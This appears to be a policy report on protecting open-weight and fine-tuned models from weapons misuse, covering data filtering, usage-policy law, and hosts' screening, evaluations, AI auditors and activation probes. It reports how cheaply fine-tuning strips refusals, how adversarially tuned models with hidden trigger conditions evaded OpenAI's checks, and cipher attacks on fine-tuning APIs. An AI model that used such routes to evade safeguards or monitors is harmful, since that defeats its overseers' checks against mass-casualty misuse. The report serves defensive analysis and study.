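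The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI announced several protections for GLM-5.3, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training is included when someone downloads the model.

GLM-5.3's results are about cyberattacks and can't simply be applied to biological or chemical weapons, but they show why capability has to be measured too. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 can build complete software exploits by itself, so an attacker who gets past its safeguards can obtain a working exploit. In biology, the user would still have to do the laboratory work.

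### Leaving the knowledge out

If further training can so easily uncover what a model knows, developers can try to keep it from learning the dangerous parts. In data filtering, the developer removes material on certain subjects before pretraining. An attacker who removes the model's refusals then also has to teach it whatever knowledge the filtering kept out.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on the full collection of documents and others on filtered versions. The filter first looked for key terms related to dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every document with enough of these terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining collection. A less strict version used a classifier during the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that contained the terms. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing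 needed for training.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless themselves but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

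The researchers saw no loss of ability elsewhere, including in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology. They also tested high-school and college biology. The results are reassuring for most customers, but virologists need the kind of material that the filter removes, and these tests don't measure how much they would lose.

Anthropic got a smaller effect from a similar experiment covering all four kinds of mass-casualty weapon. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that filtering cut a model's advantage over random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities, and preserved its beneficial capabilities.

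When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on ordinary text, the models' scores on the biology questions did not rise. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's handling of dangerous subjects, quickly lost its effect under the same fine-tuning. This may be filtering's biggest advantage for a platform whose customers are mostly honest. Harmless fine-tuning can still accidentally make a model stop refusing, but it won't teach the model the missing biology.

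The filtered models resisted deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of training, more than ten times as many as the other defences withstood. They could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, for instance by pasting in a scientific paper, though a user who has the paper can also read it, which limits the extra help. Adding circuit breaking reduced that weakness, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined several approaches. The team also tried to teach models false information about dangerous biology, expecting this to make them harder to retrain, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

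The researchers have described these results very differently. Stephen Casper, who helped lead the study, said in a University of Oxford release (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, where Casper also worked, estimate that reversing the same safeguard would cost less than $100.

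Both rest on the same experiment. Ten thousand steps is far more than the few hundred that defeat most safeguards, but a model with 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards, so each step takes little compute. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full attack takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs roughly $50. They assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model, and acknowledge that some attackers don't. Even so, Casper's statement was too strong, because the filter made the knowledge slower to restore and a well-prepared attacker could tolerate the delay.

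### A test on protein models

Maiwald and colleagues then directly measured what recovery requires in models that work with proteins instead of text. These protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect what a protein does. Developers usually release them with open weights. They are also easier to alter than leading chatbots because they are much smaller.

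The researchers trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They filtered viral proteins out of the training data to different degrees, from removing only those of viruses that infect humans to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives. Then they compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size.

Filtering had more effect on larger models. The unfiltered models became much better at predicting mutations in viral proteins between the smallest size and the largest, while the filtered models improved only 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. Side effects were slight, and on one task the two largest filtered models became marginally better with non-viral proteins. Removing much more data brought only a modest gain. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times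 as many entries as the narrowest but raised the model's error on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times as much.

The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, one family accounted for about 77.5% of the measured loss in predicting viral sequences. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had worsened predictions about mutations. A filter can therefore look effective overall but have little effect on predictions about a particular virus. The team had the resources to train each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

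Further training restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, in the largest model, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. This training slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins, but not by enough to deter anyone. An earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that some excluded knowledge returns quickly, and concluded that filtering alone isn't enough.

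The cost of restoring a model does rise with its size. The largest model was about 4.6 times the size of the next largest and took roughly three to six times as much computing to restore. If cost kept rising about in line with size, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost several thousand dollars, though this is a rough extrapolation and language models may behave differently. That sum would be a real obstacle for a lone amateur but a minor one for an organised group. It would also only have to be paid once, because whoever restored the model could share it.

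These tests measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm, and Maiwald and colleagues say no benchmark yet connects the two for this kind of model. The dollar figures also leave out the work of finding and preparing data. That work is modest here because most of the relevant protein data is public, but it could be the larger obstacle in fields where data is scarce or restricted. The study offers some support for restricting data, because removing one family of viruses from the training data mostly affected the models' skill with that family, and they didn't make up for the loss with what they had learned from other families.

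### What developers ship

Data filtering is the most tamper-resistant safeguard that developers have put into widely available models. Maiwald and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 as language models with filtered training data. Among biological models, Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms), and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins. O'Brien and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among developers that had mentioned filtering by 2025, but found that none had explained precisely what data they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. A platform hosting one of these models therefore has little basis for judging how much protection the filter gives.

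Other developers offer less, and the Future of Life Institute's comparison found no such safeguard in Alibaba's open-weight family. *Guardrails Under Test* finds that no open-weight laboratory has publicly and convincingly demonstrated refusals that an attacker cannot remove without making the model useless.

One newer approach tries to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during pretraining, so that the developer can remove that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run would then yield two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Researchers have tried this on language models of up to 5 billion parameters, far smaller than today's most capable open-weight models.

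## What do usage policies forbid, and can they be enforced in law?

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but it doesn't change the customer's contract with the company that supplied the model. The usage policy in that contract is therefore one of the few safeguards that fine-tuning can't remove. Its effect depends on what it forbids, whom it binds, and what the company can do when someone breaks it.

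### What the clauses cover

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, while the policy of Writer, a smaller company, had 14. Explicit bans on misinformation and on harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but only seven explicitly mentioned weapons.

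That figure probably understates how many developers prohibited weapons work. Klyman counted a restriction only when its wording closely matched the category. A general ban on violence or illegal activity would usually cover biological weapons too, but it leaves more room for argument about borderline cases, such as a student's questions about how a pathogen spreads.

The model policy that Thinking Machines Lab published in July 2026 bars people from using the company's models to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons that could cause mass casualties. It binds anyone who accesses, downloads or uses the weights, including modified versions. A business that builds a product on the model is responsible for its own users' compliance. On this wording, someone who gets a fine-tuned copy from a friend is bound as soon as they use it, but the friend isn't required to pass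 on the terms. The policy names no sanction and offers only an email address for reporting incidents.

The company's training service, Tinker, has separate terms with almost the opposite strengths. The usage policy in Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) never mentions weapons. It bans unlawful uses, uses that promote violence, and anything else the company considers harmful or objectionable "in our sole discretion". But the terms set clear sanctions. The company can suspend a customer immediately for a violation, and a customer whose contract it ends for a breach loses the 30 days that others get to download their data and weights. The terms allow the company to monitor customers but don't oblige it to. The July policy prevails if the two documents conflict over use of the models it covers. Customers who tune another developer's model must also follow that developer's terms,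 to which Thinking Machines Lab is not a party.

Older policies from the largest developers were mostly broader. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, quote a January 2025 OpenAI policy that forbade users to "develop or use weapons". Anthropic's June 2024 policy banned creating or exchanging illegal or highly regulated weapons, and Google's December 2024 policy included a general ban on dangerous or illegal activities. These companies could close the account of anyone who broke the rules on the company's servers. Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models, put its restrictions in the licence. The Llama 2 restrictions included a ban on promoting or planning violence or terrorism.

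Developers also differ on whether users may remove a model's safeguards. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, a later model, forbade any intentional removal of safety measures, and Henderson and Lemley point out that it made no exception for good-faith research. The Thinking Machines Lab policy appears to ban removing safeguards only when someone does so to do something else the policy prohibits. If so, a researcher could remove the safeguards to test the model, but the wording is awkward enough that a cautious university lawyer might advise against relying on that reading.

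It is hard to tell how often companies enforce these policies. Of ten leading developers that Klyman discusses, three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users reasons for their decisions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on what they disclose, has five indicators on usage policies, including how often a company takes action. To make room for these, it dropped the indicators on whether companies justify enforcement to users and allow appeals, so later editions won't show whether more developers have started giving users reasons.

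### Models with no weapons clause

Many open-weight models have no usage policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of 500 top models had permissive open-source licences, most often Apache 2.0. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doesn't allow a licence to restrict use by field of activity. A developer who chooses a standard open-source licence therefore can't use it to forbid weapons work or any other use.

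An earlier count, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), covered a wider range of models on Hugging Face and found almost the same share, 61.5%. Another 12.1% had a Responsible AI Licence, which lists forbidden uses. Prominent model families released without such restrictions included Mistral's models, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi. Mistral also appears in Klyman's survey because it had a usage policy for its own online service. A company can therefore forbid a use on its own servers but have no control over that use once someone downloads the weights.

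Building a chemical weapon is illegal even if the model's licence is permissive, but under such a licence the developer has no legal claim of its own against someone who uses the model to try.

Even when a licence restricts use, people often drop the restriction as they modify and share the model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that the restrictions in the licences for Llama and Google's Gemma generally pass to models derived from them. But *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), which traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, found that in 35.5% of cases where a model went into an application, the application's developer dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms.

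*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found the same drift between models and the versions people derive from them, and suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Some of these changes are probably mistakes, but the next person to download the model still sees a permissive label and may honestly believe that no restrictions apply.

### What does the developer own?

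Software owners usually enforce their licences through copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, so the owner can grant permission on conditions and sue anyone who copies it without meeting them, even someone who never signed anything. Henderson and Lemley argue that this approach probably fails for AI models under US law, because developers don't own a copyright in the parts that matter.

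The US Copyright Office requires a human author and won't register material that a machine produces from a prompt alone. Most developers disclaim ownership of their models' outputs anyway, or assign whatever rights they have to the user.

It is similarly doubtful that copyright protects the weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Courts do protect compiled programs, which humans also can't read, but those are translated from code that somebody wrote, and nobody wrote the weights. The weights are also arguably functional, more like a procedure than a text, and copyright doesn't protect procedures.

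A developer would struggle to claim rights in the training data instead, because developers mostly collect that data from other people and the United States has no separate right in databases. Arguing that a model contains copies of its training data would also be dangerous for a company that is denying this in lawsuits brought by authors. The software that runs the model probably does qualify for copyright, but users can easily replace it with other software.

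No court has settled whether model weights qualify for copyright. But if Henderson and Lemley are right, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract to enforce a weapons clause, and contract is much weaker against people who never agreed to it.

### Is there a contract, and with whom?

A contract needs agreement, and companies seek it in different ways online. Courts generally enforce terms that the user had to click to accept, but they don't enforce terms that are merely posted somewhere on the site. Terms fall between these cases when a notice near the sign-up button states that using the service means accepting them. Henderson and Lemley think the legal requirements are minimal and that any company could meet them.

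Companies can still fail to make their terms binding. In October 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send a customer's lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI to private arbitration, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). The judge found that the sign-up page for xAI's chatbot, Grok, hadn't given reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms when the customer created an account in March 2025. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* describes a similar ruling in a privacy case, about a clause that fixed where users could sue. Neither dispute concerned a usage policy, but a user accused of breaking one could make the same objection. A clearer sign-up page would solve the problem for new customers.

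The next obstacle is preemption. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims, and contract claims arise under state law. Courts disagree about which contract claims this rule covers. In 1996 one federal appeals court held that an ordinary contract between two parties differs enough from copyright to avoid preemption, and many courts have followed it. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court decided that its contract claim was still an attempt to control copying. In 2024 a California judge dismissed similar claims by the social media company X because enforcing its terms would create a private copyright system.

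These cases most threaten clauses that forbid customers from using a model's outputs to train a competitor, since those clauses are close to a ban on copying. Henderson and Lemley think narrow rules about responsible use have a better chance of surviving, especially those furthest from copying, but they warn that even these could face strong challenges if other courts adopt the California judge's reasoning. A ban on helping to make mass-casualty weapons is specific, has almost nothing to do with copying and serves an obvious public interest, so it should be among the easiest terms in the document to defend.

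A more serious difficulty is that a contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose Alice accepts a developer's policy, downloads the weights, removes the refusals and uploads the result with no terms attached. Bob then downloads it. The developer may have a claim against Alice, but Bob never agreed to anything. Copyright would have solved this, because it applies to everyone. The Thinking Machines Lab policy treats use as agreement, which is meant to cover people like Bob, but he has a good defence if nobody told him the policy existed.

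Henderson and Lemley also doubt that the remaining legal routes would help much. US computer hacking law punishes people who get into systems or areas they have no right to enter. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, it hasn't covered people who merely misuse something they may lawfully access, and somebody who downloaded the weights already has access to all of them. A separate law prohibits bypassing copyright locks, but the Copyright Office has taken the position that it doesn't prohibit getting round a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning.

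Finally, a company that wins in court may gain little from it. Damages for breach of contract compensate for the company's own losses, which are hard to measure when someone misuses a model. In a weapons case, most of the harm would fall on victims who have no contract with the company.

### Who has sued?

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. Meta had sent takedown requests to websites hosting its first Llama model without permission, but gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests.

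Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a suit the company filed in December 2024 against ten unidentified people, accusing them of breaking US law and its usage policy. They had allegedly used stolen customer credentials to reach an image generator and make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The claims listed in Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* include computer fraud, bypassing copyright protections and racketeering. Microsoft didn't have to depend on its usage policy, because the defendants had allegedly broken in.

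According to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*, the suit led to court orders that let Microsoft seize a website connected to the group, and members began to blame one another. Some defendants had allegedly built tools to bypass the safeguards, and others had allegedly supplied them to users at different prices. A business like that is a much better target for a lawsuit than one of its customers, because stopping it affects everyone it supplies.

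In July 2026 xAI went further and sued one of its own users, a South Carolina man it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes it as the first known lawsuit by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced. xAI alleges that he opened several accounts under false identities and kept rewording his prompts after Grok refused. It is seeking damages and a court order permanently banning him. The usage policy is central this time, and KEYT quotes the complaint's allegation that he breached both it and the terms of service.

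The case could show whether a US court will enforce a usage policy against an individual. But it concerns a closed service, where xAI had a direct relationship with the user and its own records of what he did. Even a complete victory for xAI would be little guide to whether a licence for downloaded weights can be enforced. The man was also facing criminal charges before xAI acted.

### Five jobs for a weapons clause

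A company might want a usage policy for several purposes, including enforcement in court, and the policy's value for each depends heavily on the user. It may help a careless or curious user who hasn't thought about where the limits are, but it is less likely to deter someone planning mass murder, who has already accepted enormous risks.

| What a clause might do | Person planning mass murder | Careless or curious user |
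|---|---|---|
| Deter misuse | Almost nothing | Some effect, if the user knows the rule |
| Justify suspension | Useful if the host notices in time | Useful, though a warning may be enough |
| Support a lawsuit | Little use before an attack or after it | Possible, but the company has usually lost little |
| Shift liability | Worth little, since an attacker can rarely pay | Matters most to businesses with assets |
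| State a norm | No effect on intentions | Helps if the wording is clear |

Usage policies do least to deter the people who pose the greatest danger. Under US federal law, developing a biological weapon can lead to life imprisonment, and someone prepared to risk that won't be deterred by the threat of losing an account. Ordinary users are easier to influence but rarely read the rules. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, cite an earlier study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to a site's terms. Those who do know the terms may feel bound by them even if a court wouldn't enforce them. Henderson and Lemley cite evidence that people treat contracts this way, and worry that the terms therefore discourage honest safety research without stopping bad actors.

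Suspending a customer is the most practical way to enforce a weapons clause, because the company doesn't have to prove anything in court first and suspension cuts off access however dangerous the customer is. But the clause adds little to the company's power to suspend. Thinking Machines Lab can end a Tinker contract at any time and for any reason, so it could remove a suspected weapon-maker even though its service policy doesn't mention weapons. A specific clause mainly makes the decision easier to explain and harder to dispute. Suspension doesn't affect a copy the customer has already downloaded, and a determined person can return under another name, as the defendant in xAI's case allegedly did.

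Liability clauses are likely to have more effect on businesses. Newman and Sawicki found that all 86 AI tools they studied had terms, and virtually all included an indemnity, which is a promise by the user to cover the provider's losses. Their main concern is copyright, but some indemnities cover much more. Thinking Machines Lab requires Tinker customers to cover losses from any breach of its usage policy and from their fine-tuning in general. This indemnity has no cap, although the contract limits each side's other liabilities, with a few exceptions, to the greater of $100 or a year's fees.

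A small company that tunes a model for chemistry teachers might accidentally weaken its refusals. If a user then did something terrible with the model and the victims sued Thinking Machines Lab, the indemnity could leave the small company owing far more than its annual revenue. That gives the company a strong reason to test the model before offering it to anyone. But victims can still sue the host, since they never agreed to the indemnity, and it is worth only what the customer can pay. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) reports that xAI wants the defendant to cover its losses if his alleged victims sue the company, but one person may be unable to cover large claims.

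A usage policy also states a norm, which may affect the model more than its users. Klyman notes that OpenAI filtered some content that broke its usage policies out of GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse some prohibited requests. Meta and Anthropic also linked their models' training or testing to their policies. A policy can therefore influence the answers millions of people get from a chatbot, even if none of them read it. Fine-tuning can undo this effect by removing the refusals that implement the policy.

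Norms can also create a false sense of security. When a US government agency asked about open models in 2024, Meta cited its usage policy for Llama 2 as part of its approach to responsible release. Henderson and Lemley advise policymakers to be sceptical of such assurances until a court has tested the terms. Their caution is most justified for open weights, because the developer cannot enforce its rules by closing accounts, as a company that runs its own service can.

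### What statutes add

A statute avoids the problems of agreement and ownership because it binds people whether or not they accepted any terms. This is why Henderson and Lemley want legislatures, rather than companies, to decide which uses of AI to forbid. Laws against biological and chemical weapons already cover someone planning mass murder, whether that person uses a closed chatbot, a model stripped of its safeguards or a library book. They are harder to apply to someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the model with no particular attack in mind.

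Some governments instead regulate the companies in between. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to warn, restrict or suspend users who engage in illegal activities. California's AI Transparency Act, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content, works through contracts. It requires developers to include certain terms in their licences and to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled the labelling. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much with open-weight models, because it relies on the kind of licence they think courts may not enforce.

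The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose any usage policy to regulators and to companies that build on their models. But as Klyman points out, the Act doesn't require developers to enforce the policy or to forbid any particular use. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of what their customers have agreed to.

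The Act can also treat someone who modifies a model as a provider. Their duties then cover only the modification, and include documenting what they changed and what new training data they used. Under an indicative threshold in guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, the person modifying a model becomes a provider when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

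For a model that took $30 million of computing to train, the threshold would be about $10 million at the same prices. The researchers who removed a leading closed model's refusals in 2023 spent less than $0.20. Almost everyone who removes a model's refusals will therefore fall far below the threshold, while a company that retrains a model extensively on tax law could exceed it.

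## Can a platform detect a dangerous model before hosting it?

A host can't enforce a usage policy until it knows someone has broken it, so it has to do its own checking. A company that both trains and runs a customised model can screen the training data and test the finished model before anyone uses it. OpenAI and Microsoft do both, although neither publishes much detail.

### Screening the training data

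Microsoft screens customers' training data on Azure, its cloud platform, before training starts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* lists four kinds of content the screen looks for: violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Customers can't change the severity thresholds. Microsoft lets some of them loosen the filters on deployed models, but this doesn't affect the screening of training data.

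OpenAI's customer guide doesn't describe how the company screens fine-tuning data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quoted a message saying that a file was rejected either because too many examples violated OpenAI's usage policies or because the file was an attempt to create model outputs that violate them. The phrase "too many" suggests that the screen allows a few such examples.

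Violence is the closest of Microsoft's four categories to weapons work. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* defines it as language about physically hurting or killing, including language that "describes weapons, etc." But under the same definitions, such terms count as safe in a scientific or medical context, and Azure's filters take no action on content rated safe. Microsoft's *content filter* documentation still had the same four categories in April 2026.

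These categories suit abusive text, which a program can often recognise from its wording. Dangerous biology mostly reads like ordinary biology, and a laboratory protocol may contain no violent words. A screen for weapons work would have to identify the subject and assess whether the detail was unusual for that customer's business.

Judging training examples one at a time also has limits. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* that every example can look harmless even when the set as a whole is harmful. Accidental damage is even harder to see in the data, because harmless examples like those Fraser and colleagues used can cause it.

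Data screening should work better against customers who try to teach a model a specialist scientific subject than against those who only remove its refusals. Removing refusals takes very little data, but teaching a subject requires material about it, which a screen can detect. O'Brien and colleagues screened an entire pretraining dataset for key terms in dangerous biology with little compute, and a host could run a similar filter over a customer's much smaller file. The filter would also flag vaccine developers and hospital laboratories, so it would be more useful for deciding which jobs to examine than for rejecting them.

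### Testing the finished model

Once training ends, OpenAI assesses the new model's behaviour in 13 categories, including threatening harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, propaganda, sensitive data, violence and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations, since its tests may not cover their particular use.

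Microsoft's test simulates a conversation with the tuned model and checks for the same four kinds of harm as its data screen. If the model produces harmful content above an acceptable rate, the customer can't deploy it and doesn't pay for the training.

Neither company's published list has a category for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. At OpenAI, a question about making a nerve agent would presumably count as "illicit", a category whose example is a request for advice on shoplifting. Combining such different requests under one threshold could hide a serious failure. Suppose the category has 200 test questions, four of them about weapons, and a model passes if it fails no more than 5%. A model that answers all four weapons questions and refuses the other 196 has a failure rate of 2%, so it passes. (These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's guide doesn't give the real ones.)

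Both companies may run tests that they don't publish. In 2026 an OpenAI customer posted a log of a training job under the title *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*. The log includes a test called "refusals_v3", which isn't among the 13 categories and ran while OpenAI was evaluating the model against its usage policies. The name suggests that the test checks whether the model still refuses what it should, which could include weapons requests.

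Microsoft has a separate process for the most severe risks. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), outside experts inform the risk models that guide its testing of high-risk capabilities, including which scenarios and kinds of attacker to prioritise. However, the framework concerns advanced models and doesn't establish that Microsoft runs those tests on each customer's fine-tuned copy.

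Hosting companies have a good reason to keep their test questions secret, since a customer who knew them could train a model to refuse only those questions. But a company could disclose that it tests for weapons, and roughly how many questions it asks, without revealing the questions. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether it has a demanding test or none.

Egler and colleagues deliberately trained eight harmful models through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and all eight evaded its defences, so passing both checks doesn't prove that a model is safe. The researchers chose methods known to be hard to detect, so the result doesn't show what share of harmful jobs OpenAI stops.

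OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027, so its checks will have little left to screen after that. Microsoft's checks will matter for longer because Azure will go on training two OpenAI models. *Fine-tune gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini only on Microsoft Foundry* (davevoutila, 2026), a company blog post, reports that hundreds of customers use tuned versions of these models.

### Why a pass rate can miss the worst answers

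A pass rate over many questions measures a model's typical behaviour, which is usually what matters. A shop can apologise if its assistant is rude to one customer in a thousand. With mass-casualty weapons, most of the risk lies in a few answers that would be extremely harmful if they were correct and reached someone able to use them. A model that answers 0.5% of illicit requests, all about nerve agents, has a better pass rate than one that answers 3%, all about petty theft, but could do far more harm.

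Small tests also miss answers that a model gives only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models with their safety training intact. They first took one answer to each question, with the model set to always pick the most likely next word, then drew 10,000 varied answers per question and counted the questions that produced at least one harmful answer.

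For one of Meta's models, that share rose from 1.6% to 74%. For one of Alibaba's, it rose from 1.6% to 63.9%, so two models that looked equally safe on single answers differed after repetition. For the best of the five models, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repetition alone produced these increases, without any trick to get round the safeguards.

Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate the results because each question had 10,000 answers. If the judge wrongly labeled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 63% of questions with no harmful answers would appear to have one. Its error rate was probably lower, because otherwise the best model's result would have been much higher than 17.9%. If the error rate was similar for all five models, most of the questions counted in the 74% did get a harmful answer.

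For a host, the difficulty is the number of answers it would have to check. If a test of *n* independent answers finds nothing harmful, the host can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about

*3 / n*

A host would need around 30,000 test answers, none of them harmful, to show that a model gives a harmful answer less than once in 10,000 attempts. That much testing might be practical for one important model but not for every customer's fine-tuning job, particularly if experts have to read the answers.

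Angell and colleagues reduce the number with a technique called importance sampling. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful ones far more often, and then give each answer a weight:

*weight = P(answer from the real model) / P(answer from the unsafe version)*

Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers out of 500, and is 1,000 times more likely than the real model to give each of those 50. Each then counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimated rate for the real model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In the paper's tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. A host that holds the weights could use the same method.

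They also found that harmless rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a host shouldn't rely much on a good result from one version of a question. The pattern across many questions was more informative, and predicted fairly accurately how the model would behave on new questions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated how likely each test question was to draw out a bad answer, and found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably as they added questions. This let them forecast failures, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of estimate to models whose internal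 workings the tester can't see, though it measures runaway use of computing resources.

These methods matter most for a model that behaves well nearly all the time. A stripped model that answers almost everything will fail an ordinary test, provided the test covers the right subjects. Rare answers are also less useful to an attacker than you might expect from the percentages, because someone who gets one apparently helpful reply after thousands of refusals still has to work out whether it is correct.

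### An AI auditor

A host could investigate each tuned model individually instead of giving them all the same questions. Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini built an AI agent to do this. Schulman works at Thinking Machines Lab, which runs the Tinker training service, and Carlini works at Anthropic.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model. Its tools let it read the training examples, get a summary of the whole file, and query the model before and after fine-tuning. It could also write code and run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to test for possible problems it had identified. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

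The adapted benchmark mattered because many of the harmful models looked fairly safe on the standard one. They misbehaved only under conditions their trainer knew. An auditor that had read the training data could sometimes work out those conditions and test for them.

The researchers ran the auditor 20 times on each of the eight harmful models and five harmless ones. With all its tools, it detected the harm in 56.2% of audits of harmful models, at a 1% false positive rate, and caught every harmful model at least once. The detection rate was 19.4% with only the standard benchmark and 23.1% with only the training data, so most of its success came from combining the two kinds of evidence.

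The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. Those audits also covered only five harmless models, which can't represent everything that customers do. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the same version of the auditor detected only 6.2% of harmful cases.

A more elaborate version ran ten separate audits of a model and gave the reports to a supervising agent, which could read the full records and investigate further. Using only the training data and questions to the two models, it detected 49.4% of harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. It costs roughly ten times as much to run.

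Some of the false alarms were partly justified. One harmless fine-tuning job taught a model a language with little written material, and the model then occasionally answered requests it should have refused, though not very helpfully. In such a case the customer has done nothing wrong, but fine-tuning has weakened the model's safeguards. A good auditor will find both malicious customers and unsafe models, so a host has to decide which it is looking for.

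The study wasn't about weapons in particular, and safeguards would also complicate using the auditor to check for weapons risks. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet because Anthropic's stronger model at the time, Claude Opus 4, had safeguards that made it refuse to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. A host that wanted to use the best available model as an auditor would need that model's developer to grant an exemption from such safeguards.

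The choice of model affected the results. In one setup, Sonnet 4 detected 20.3% and OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6%. Today's models are much more capable than Sonnet 4, so an auditor using one would probably detect more. Attackers can improve too, and the researchers concede that the 2025 auditor could still be evaded frequently.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A host that holds a model's weights can examine its internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can reveal something about how the model has interpreted a request. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in these numbers.

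*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested probes on models fine-tuned on data containing disguised harmful material. The probes detected harmful requests with over 99% accuracy, even when the disguises were absent from the probes' training data, and had low to moderate false positive rates. They outperformed both a separate trusted model that read the requests and the tuned model when it was asked to judge them. This is encouraging because the tuned model has to understand a request even when the disguise hides its meaning from anyone reading the text.

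The test covered only seven harmful models and one broad type of attack, and the paper recommends using its benchmark alongside other safety evaluations. Probes also run while customers are using the model, so a host can't use them to decide beforehand whether to accept it. Even a "moderate" false positive rate could produce many false alarms, because probes check every request rather than checking each job once.

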